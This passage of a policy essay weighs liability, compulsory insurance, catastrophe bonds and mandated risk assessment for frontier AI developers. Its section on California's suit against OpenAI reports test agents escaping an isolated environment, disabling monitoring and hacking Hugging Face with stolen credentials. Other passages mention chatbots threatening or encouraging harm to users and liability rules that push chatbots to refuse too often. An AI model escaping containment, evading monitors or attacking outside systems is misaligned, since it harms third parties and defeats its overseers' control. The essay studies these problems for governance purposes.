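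The chance that victims can trace an attack to a developer differs between developers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that victims can identify a model more easily if the developer runs it on its own servers and logs its use than if the developer has released the weights. Suppose each attack causes $100 million in harm, and victims can trace 80% of attacks to a developer that keeps records and 20% to one that has released its weights. Courts should then multiply damages by 1.25 for the first developer and by 5 for the second. If they doubled damages for both, the first would pay an average of $160 million per attack and the second $40 million, so developers would be better off without records.

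### Making developers pay for one another

Larger awards don't help when the developer has already run out of money. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that other frontier developers pay the damages that the developer can't. The proposal is modeled on American insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer was.

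Suppose a catastrophe costs $500 billion and the responsible developer can pay $100 billion. A rival liable for a quarter of the remainder would owe $100 billion. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand, the rival's expected loss is $100 million, and it would gain by spending up to that amount to prevent the catastrophe. Friedman expects developers to press one another to adopt safety practices and accept outside audits. They would also have a reason to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, because a safer competitor would be less likely to cause harm they had to help pay for.

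Developers might still wait for one another to pay for new tools, since each would save only its own share of the uncovered losses that a tool prevented. Friedman suggests that developers could agree to share the work, with an exemption from antitrust law if they need one.

Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure the developer's size. Two equally large developers would owe the same amount even if one had tested for far more dangers. Developers would also have trouble watching for dangers that none of them had thought of, and the gaps in their published research suggest that they tend to overlook the same ones.

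One worry is moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals were going to pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. That developer then has just as much to lose as before, and the uncovered cost falls on its rivals instead of its victims. But bankruptcy could be harmful if the developer was close to an important safety discovery, so Friedman also considers making the rivals pay earlier and treating their contributions as loans. The proposal depends on courts finding developers liable and on the rest of the industry having enough money.

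### The defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence should remain the main basis for suing AI developers. One reason is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models produce. For example, a user might ask a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is safe. Under strict liability, the developer pays if the user overdoses on purpose, but earns almost nothing extra when an answer keeps someone safe. So it has a reason to make the chatbot refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

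Weil has suggested that governments could subsidise useful AI to make up for this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't affect the answer about medicine, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the chatbot refused. A subsidy for each kind of useful answer would be too complicated to run.

This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against the Future of Life Institute's bill, which covers only catastrophes. But the bill adds up deaths over 12 months, so it might apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users if courts linked the chatbot to 100 separate suicides.

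Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law can't deal with unpredictable behaviour, because a court can decide that releasing the model was itself careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The argument is convincing when the developer should have known that a substantial danger remained, but less so when nobody had reason to suspect one. A court would have to decide how much suspicion was reasonable.

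Another argument concerns harm that a developer can't pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three levels of precautions. The table shows its costs under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total cost |
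|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 205 |

Comprehensive precautions are best for society, but the developer chooses basic ones because they cost it the least. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives it a reason to do more, because a developer that takes enough care may not have to pay for the harm it causes. If a jury would accept advanced precautions as reasonable, the developer would pay only their cost of 50, so it would prefer them to basic ones.

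However, a court that compared costs and benefits would not accept advanced precautions. Comprehensive precautions cost 150 more and prevent another 800 of expected harm, so the court should require them. The developer would then go back to basic precautions, because those and the risk of bankruptcy together cost it 60, while meeting the standard costs 200. Even without any precautions, the developer expects to lose only 100, so the threat of losing its assets can never make it spend 200. In this example, negligence therefore works better than strict liability only if the court demands less than it should.

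Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may have trouble proving that a developer was negligent, because the evidence is inside the company and many of the experts who could explain it have worked in the industry or depend on its goodwill. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, for instance, that fact alone would allow a jury to find the developer negligent. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety. Many American states already have a similar rule for products that plainly fail.

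The stronger version would give developers a reason to test, because a developer that had run no tests would have little evidence to show the jury. But it would do less about slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, where no single conversation looks like a malfunction.

### Whether lawsuits discourage developers from looking

Ramakrishnan's most important criticism is that any kind of liability gives developers a reason to avoid testing for dangers. Investigating a danger produces documents that victims can use in court. These documents may help prove that the model caused the harm, and they may show that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Companies in other industries have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators often make them test anyway. Ramakrishnan is especially worried about AI because governments and the public rely on developers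 to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

One reply is that tests also help a developer defend itself. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. It could not make this defence if it had never tested the model. But the defence is most useful when the model passes, so it mainly encourages developers to run tests they expect their models to pass.

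Strict liability is another possible solution, because the developer must pay whether or not it knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this a partial solution at best. Victims still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and that proof helps them more when they don't also have to show carelessness. Juries may also award more for pain and suffering when they learn that a company knew of a danger.

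The problem of proof is most serious when a developer can reduce a danger but not remove it. Suppose a model will cause $100 million of harm and victims can trace 30% of it to the developer. The developer will pay $30 million. If it investigates, it can reduce the harm to $50 million, but its records will allow victims to trace 60%. It will still pay $30 million in damages, plus the cost of the investigation and the repair. Courts could solve this by multiplying damages so that the developer owed $100 million without the investigation and $50 million with it, but they would have to estimate how much harm victims had failed to trace.

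Weil's formula partly guards against deliberate ignorance. The court would base *N* on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model, so avoiding a test would not automatically lower the damages. The court would still need evidence of how likely a catastrophe was, which Weil suggests outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could provide. The court would then depend less on the developer's own tests.

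Ramakrishnan suggests several changes for legislatures to consider. A developer that harmed someone would owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such experts would have to pay with their own money. Otherwise, they might lose little more than their jobs and shares when the company failed. A developer could also owe a penalty for leaving out a precaution that a comparable competitor had used, although this would not help with a danger that every developer had overlooked.

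All these penalties depend on a victim first winning a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and to let independent parties check their work. The argument is based mostly on reasoning and experience with other dangerous products, since there is little evidence yet of how AI developers respond to the threat of lawsuits.

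### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defects. Courts can order a manufacturer to hand over evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

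The directive keeps the development-risk defence, but courts must also consider scientific knowledge that emerges after release while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through software updates. Member states can remove the defence for specific types of product if they can show that removing it is in the public interest.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under a federal law based on product liability. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. California has already passed a law that stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

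American courts have not settled whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.ai after her teenage son killed himself. A federal trial court in Florida allowed the case to continue in 2025 and held that the chatbot was a product for product liability purposes. Character.ai and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or its maker was careless.

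### California's case against OpenAI

Product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan points out that it therefore misses harm from models that developers use internally, and cites an incident in July 2026 as an example. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the company's servers. The European directive would not help a victim like Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim under it.

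California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, making two claims described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under its Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint says that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

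California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI companies would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately, but the orders for OpenAI to change its testing and surrender profits may matter more. No court has ruled on either claim.

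California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

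Those reports may now help the state's case. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Ramakrishnan expects this kind of use to discourage investigation. Yet California also complains that OpenAI has disclosed too little to show how large the problem is. A competitor that has never counted its own losses of control would have no count to give a state investigator, and could reduce its exposure to the deception claim by making fewer public promises about safety. An order to monitor agents would reduce the advantage of not counting, but it would bind only OpenAI.

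## Requiring developers to insure against catastrophe

A developer that expects no accident, or couldn't pay for one, may ignore the threat of damages. Compulsory insurance turns the possible loss into a yearly premium. It also gives the insurer a reason to check on the developer, because the insurer will lose money if the developer is careless. These incentives depend on liability. As Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a developer that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to buy cover.

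### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Insurers can make their customers safer by charging careful firms less, inspecting the firms they cover, refusing to cover those that lack basic precautions, and making each customer pay the first part of any loss. They also pay for research. American car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Fire insurers founded the main organisation that writes America's model fire codes, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

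The danger is moral hazard, in which the developer may take less care because the insurer will pay for any accident. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the premium reflects the developer's precautions. In the earlier example, testing a model and fixing any hazard cost $4 million on average and prevented $10 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and must insure against the full $1 billion accident, and the insurer sets the premium equal to the harm it expects.

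| Developer | No insurance | Premium ignores testing | Premium reflects testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay $1 billion | Tests | Doesn't test | Tests |
| Can pay $300 million | Doesn't test | Doesn't test | Tests |

If the premium doesn't depend on testing, a developer pays $10 million whether or not it tests, and a test only adds to its costs. So the richer developer, which would have tested without insurance, no longer does. If the insurer instead charges nothing once a developer has tested its model and fixed any hazard, each developer saves $6 million by testing.

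An insurer that can't tell which developers have run the test could make the developer pay the first part of any loss. As before, the developer would test only if it stood to lose more than $400 million, which the poorer developer doesn't have. An insurer could also refuse to cover any developer that hasn't run the test. This works even if the insurer can't estimate the risk, as long as it knows the test exists.

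### When insurance reduces harm

Trout, whose employer insures AI risks, offers a two-step method for predicting whether insurance will reduce harm. The first is to ask how far firms already fall short of reasonable care. If they take about the right amount of care, insurance can only weaken their incentives. The shortfall tends to be largest for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers. Insurance directly corrects two causes of the shortfall. Managers can't dismiss a premium as a distant cost, because it is due this year, and its size depends on the insurer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe instead of theirs.

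The second step is to ask whether the insurer will make the effort. Insurers work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialised insurers also do better than general ones. Mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Their members keep the savings when losses fall, and they press one another to be careful.

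An insurer with no competitors also has more reason to pay for tests that benefit every developer. In the earlier example, no developer would pay for the $10 million test on its own, but a single insurer covering all five would, because it would save $20 million in claims. If two insurers split the market, the one covering two developers would save only $8 million and would rather wait for the other to pay.

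Studies of pollution insurance fit this account. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution seems to have made firms less careful or to have helped only a little, while insurance for serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. Trout doesn't estimate how large the benefit would be for AI, and says the model needs more empirical testing.

A single insurer could also have a reason not to look for better precautions. Under negligence, courts often judge a firm by what the rest of its industry does. If the insurer discovers a better precaution and some of its customers adopt it, the others may become liable for accidents that the insurer would otherwise not have had to pay for. The insurer may therefore prefer to help every developer meet the existing standard without raising it. Strict liability removes this problem because the insurer pays for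 accidents whether or not the developer met the standard.

### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout argues that a badly designed mandate would achieve little. If every company that builds or uses AI had to buy $100 million of cover against ordinary mishaps, insurers would compete for customers, do little analysis and wait for claims data to set their prices. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive has no independent reason to inspect its owner and can't coordinate research among rival developers.

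The alternative is a mandate that applies only to the few companies at the frontier and covers only specified catastrophes. Each company would need a policy of about $2 billion or more. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and could not be a pure captive. The policy would have to cover attacks on critical infrastructure and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which ordinary policies exclude.

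Nobody sells such a policy. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, but that the supply would probably run out well before $2 billion. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that covers what no insurer will cover alone. Its premiums would be higher than a mutual's and it would probably invest less in prevention, so the threat of a pool might persuade developers to form a mutual.

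A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the expertise. But it would have very few members to share a loss. If five developers each paid $200 million, or 10% of the $2 billion maximum claim, the mutual would collect $1 billion in its first year, half of what it would need to cover one such claim. It would need a large reserve from the start, or other insurers to take on part of the risk.

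Trout accepts that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, so a $2 billion policy would hardly change what their victims receive. The main argument for the mandate is that the insurer would do inspections and research to protect itself.

### The government as insurer

Some disasters would be too large for any private insurer to cover. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory government programme. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, and the government would pay for the damage if a disaster followed. If a run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. Any part of the fee that reflected the risk of human extinction would simply be a tax.

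The government would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a reward if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict on average that 15% of them will put the risk above one in a thousand, and 30% do, those 30% earn the reward. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an expert's honest answer is most likely to beat the group's prediction.

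This works only if experts expect most other experts to answer honestly, but developers would save money by understating the risk. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, a formula that gives most public money to projects with many contributors. It adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to set the project's total funding. If each of the five developers contributed $400,000 to the same $10 million test, the project would receive the full $10 million, including $8 million from the government. If a single developer contributed $2 million instead, the project would receive no public money.

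Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for similar protection. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. The survey would have to distinguish between developers that take different precautions, and officials would have to choose its questions. The fee wouldn't account for any kind of disaster that they didn't think to ask about.

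### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil propose similar bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors put money into a fund, and developers pay them a yearly fee. If a type of catastrophe named in the contract occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends.

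Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund in an average year. Investors also want an extra return of several times the expected loss for taking on unfamiliar risks, so developers would pay 10–14% of the fund each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350–500 million.

Suppose the fund holds $500 million and one developer's model disables part of a power grid. If a court orders the developer to pay $300 million, the fund pays it and the investors share the remaining $200 million. If the court awards $2 billion, the fund pays $500 million and the developer still owes $1.5 billion. In a year without a catastrophe, the investors earn $50 million for bearing an expected loss of $10 million.

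Waiting for a court could leave victims unpaid for years. The contract could instead pay out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, but it is hard to pick events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the money is set aside when the event occurs and paid out after a court ruling. The contract could also pay once losses across the industry pass a threshold, although each developer would then bear less of the cost of its own failures.

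To reward safer developers, an independent index would rate each one, and those with worse ratings would pay more. If the rate on a $100 million share of the fund were 14% for the worst-rated developer and 10% for the best-rated, the worst-rated would pay $4 million more a year. The index would draw on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. A developer could improve its rating by doing well on tests that evaluators already run, but it would gain nothing by finding a hazard that the index doesn't measure, and might pay more if the discovery made its rating worse.

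### The record of cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes the strongest case against relying on insurers. It argues that cyber insurers had more than two decades to make companies safer and largely failed.

Insurers lacked data because most companies had to report only breaches of personal data and preferred to keep other cyberattacks quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

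Insurers also couldn't easily tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Closer inspection risked driving customers to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Better security did little to lower these premiums, as with the premium in the example above that doesn't depend on testing.

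Insurers often reduced their customers' legal liability instead of the risk of an attack. After an attack, an insurer might send lawyers to manage the investigation and keep its findings out of court. Some of those lawyers didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, so insurers couldn't learn from their own claims which precautions worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, where outsiders often can't see incidents and experts agree even less on what makes a system safe. An insurer could require safeguards that look good in court but do little to make the system safer.

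Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed to require certain precautions, such as a second proof of identity when logging in. It is also cheap to test an AI system by attacking it, unlike a nuclear reactor. Even a crude premium rises with the size of a developer's business, which discourages developers from expanding too fast.

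This last point is reasonable, but a developer whose premium is based on size can lower it only by doing less, so it still gains nothing by looking for hazards. Trout also notes that cyber insurance has been profitable. American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. That shows that they charged enough overall, but not that their customers became safer.

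Both sides want laws that make companies disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that 20 years ago governments could have required reports of cyberattacks if they hadn't expected insurers to collect the data.

### The record of nuclear insurance

The best evidence for Trout's side comes from nuclear power. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory and capped operators' liability. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the coverage.

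According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each US nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A court can raise each share by another 5%, which brings the total from both layers to more than $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that.

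A utility may therefore have to pay $158 million for an accident at another company's plant. Friedman's proposal would similarly make frontier developers pay one another's unpaid damages. The insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. After that accident, the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers from other plants to review each plant.

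The insurers also inspect plants themselves. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers and charges more for plants that do badly. Its ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports and with the Institute's normally confidential safety scores. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%.

The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government. Their premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation, according to a 1981 study. A 1975 government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But the 1981 study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the insurers may have had evidence that the government's experts lacked in 1975.

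It's hard to say how much of the improvement in safety was due to insurance, because the plants also needed licences and federal inspectors watched them throughout. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the system as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies. A reactor also changes little from one year to the next, while an AI developer may release several new models in that time. Above all, everyone involved knew from the beginning that a core might melt, so the nuclear record is good evidence that insurers can help manage a known danger but weaker evidence that they would find a new one.

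AI developers are also still far from being offered the rates that nuclear operators pay. In 2025 the operator of a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2%. The 6–10% that insurers mentioned to Trout is 30 to 50 times as much.

### What insurers offer in late 2026

Insurers are withdrawing from AI risks faster than they are taking them on. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms that most American insurers use, introduced optional clauses excluding harm from generative AI. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. According to National Law Review's *The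 AI Exclusion Wave*, one of Verisk's clauses removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. For developers, the problem is that the available policies are far too small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That is a fortieth of what Trout's mandate would require. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI's total cover is reportedly about $300 million, according to CSIS.

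Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers worry most about a single fault that causes thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in AI Central's *The coverage gap* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 or $500 million from one company, but not the failure of a model that many of their customers use. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

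That report, whose contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, still argues that businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. Insurers would first have to share data on incidents, agree on standards and test systems themselves instead of waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues think the most extreme risks, such as a model that escapes control, will require new institutions, possibly including a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government support.

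### Whether an insurer would price an unidentified risk

An insurer can't charge for a hazard it has never considered. If nobody has thought of the hazard in the worked example, the insurer adds nothing to the premium for it, so the developer saves nothing by testing, just as if its own managers had assigned it a probability of zero.

The history of insurance supports this. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they have recognised the risk, even with little data, but badly misjudge risks they haven't recognised. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then withdrew cover or raised prices so sharply that Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years and coped fairly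 well with the COVID-19 pandemic, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

Most of the AI risk that insurers cover is in policies that don't mention AI, as terrorism risk was before 2001. Aon estimates the share at more than 90%, so insurers are probably not charging for much of this risk. Once they notice a danger, they can exclude it at the next renewal, which is often cheaper than getting a developer to fix it. The new AI policies also leave gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain.

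A mandate that barred exclusions would prevent this. But if the law listed the catastrophes to cover, an insurer would have little reason to look for others. The law could instead define a catastrophe by the amount of harm, whatever the cause, as the Future of Life Institute's bill does. The insurer would then have to pay for harm from dangers it had overlooked, which would give it a financial reason to search for them.

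Nuclear insurers provide a modest example. They created their pool to cover major accidents, but their policies also exposed them to claims from workers who had received radiation during routine work. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains that the insurers came to see these claims as a more realistic source of losses, and that their engineers inspected plants partly to prevent them. But the danger of radiation was already well known, and insurers would charge much more for AI cover that included unidentified dangers, if they offered it at all.

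Trout proposes making insurers look for overlooked risks. American law already has insurers model terrorist attacks that have never happened, and a mandate could require similar exercises for AI, perhaps with the government's help. Insurers could then at least account for the disasters they imagine when setting premiums. But these exercises depend on what developers tell insurers about their AI models, and a developer whose premium rises with every new hazard has a reason not to look for any, unless the insurer or the law requires it to.

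## Requiring developers to search for risks, with fines for failing to

A legislature can order developers to look for risks and fine those that don't. The order applies before anyone gets hurt, so no victim has to trace the harm to a particular model. A start-up that couldn't pay for a $20 billion accident can still pay a $10 million fine. A careful developer is also at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals have to do the same work.

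A rule requiring developers to search for risks is hard to write. A list of required tests can miss the same dangers that developers miss, but a general requirement to look for anything that might go wrong leaves an official to judge whether developers looked hard enough.

### Rules that produce evidence

Many politicians and researchers want good evidence of a danger before governments regulate it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers took a similar position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, at least for rules that would be hard to reverse. Their caution has some merit, because a ban based on a wrong guess can keep a useful product off the market for years.

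*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers of AI. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also prefer to study effects they can measure in a laboratory. For example, they can easily detect a model insulting an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in the ideas it associates with that group is harder to detect. And there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers to discount the warnings.

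A government that waits for evidence will tend to regulate the dangers that somebody has already studied. Other dangers stay neglected, and the lack of research on them becomes a reason not to regulate them.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what a company may do, from process regulation, which governs how it goes about its work. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. When risks are poorly understood, it can make sense to postpone a ban, but rules that make companies investigate become more urgent. Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully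 met nine of the 15 and the United States met one.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. The seventeen researchers also favoured a registry, outside testing and incident reports, though they didn't say which of these the law should require. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban. The main remaining disagreement is whether to make the search for evidence compulsory. The argument for acting early is stronger on this point, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to collect it.

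### Documents that a court can read later

Ramakrishnan objected to liability because a company that investigates a danger creates documents its opponents can use in court. Casper and colleagues agree that this affects how companies behave. They quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later incriminate the company. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision in which Ford's internal communications about risk helped the injured side win.

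Their solution is to make the documents compulsory, so that developers learn about hazards and have to pay damages if they leave them unfixed. In the worked example, a developer has no reason to test when courts judge it only by what it knew. Now suppose the law makes it run the $2 million test and write down the result. One time in ten, the test will find a hazard. The developer will then spend $20 million on the fix, because if it leaves the hazard alone, the victims' lawyers will find the record and it can expect to pay $100 million in damages.

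Fines for failing to search for risks work only if the developer has enough money to lose. A developer that could pay no more than $200 million would still not address the hazard. The law must also require companies to test, not just to publish their results, because Polinsky and Shavell showed that a duty to publish can make companies test less.

A developer could still run a weak test and file a reassuring report. Casper and colleagues therefore propose letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. A company would then have to explain why it had not tested for something that all its competitors had tested for. None of the seven jurisdictions in their survey had given courts that power.

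They consider two objections. The first is cost, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that the documents may lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits. They accept that this could happen, but point out that officials would be responding to what the documents revealed. That is a good answer for the public, but it gives a developer no reason to write a revealing document, so the details of each law matter a great deal.

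### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks of these models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

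The code names four risks that a developer must always assess, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks. It starts by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and reports of accidents and near misses. It then considers where each risk might come from and how it might spread, and keeps those that count as systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and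 assesses the model again. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the market.

The European rules cover unlisted risks. One example is the danger that trading agents from several companies together cause a market crash, as simpler algorithms did in 2010. The code's examples of what to consider include economic security, and its list of possible causes includes collusion and conflict between AI systems. A developer that followed the process honestly would be unlikely to miss this risk.

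Whether the code covers dependence on a chatbot is less certain. The code's examples also include public mental health, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people can become attached to quite simple chatbots. A developer could therefore remove dependence from its list of risks and still say that it had followed the code.

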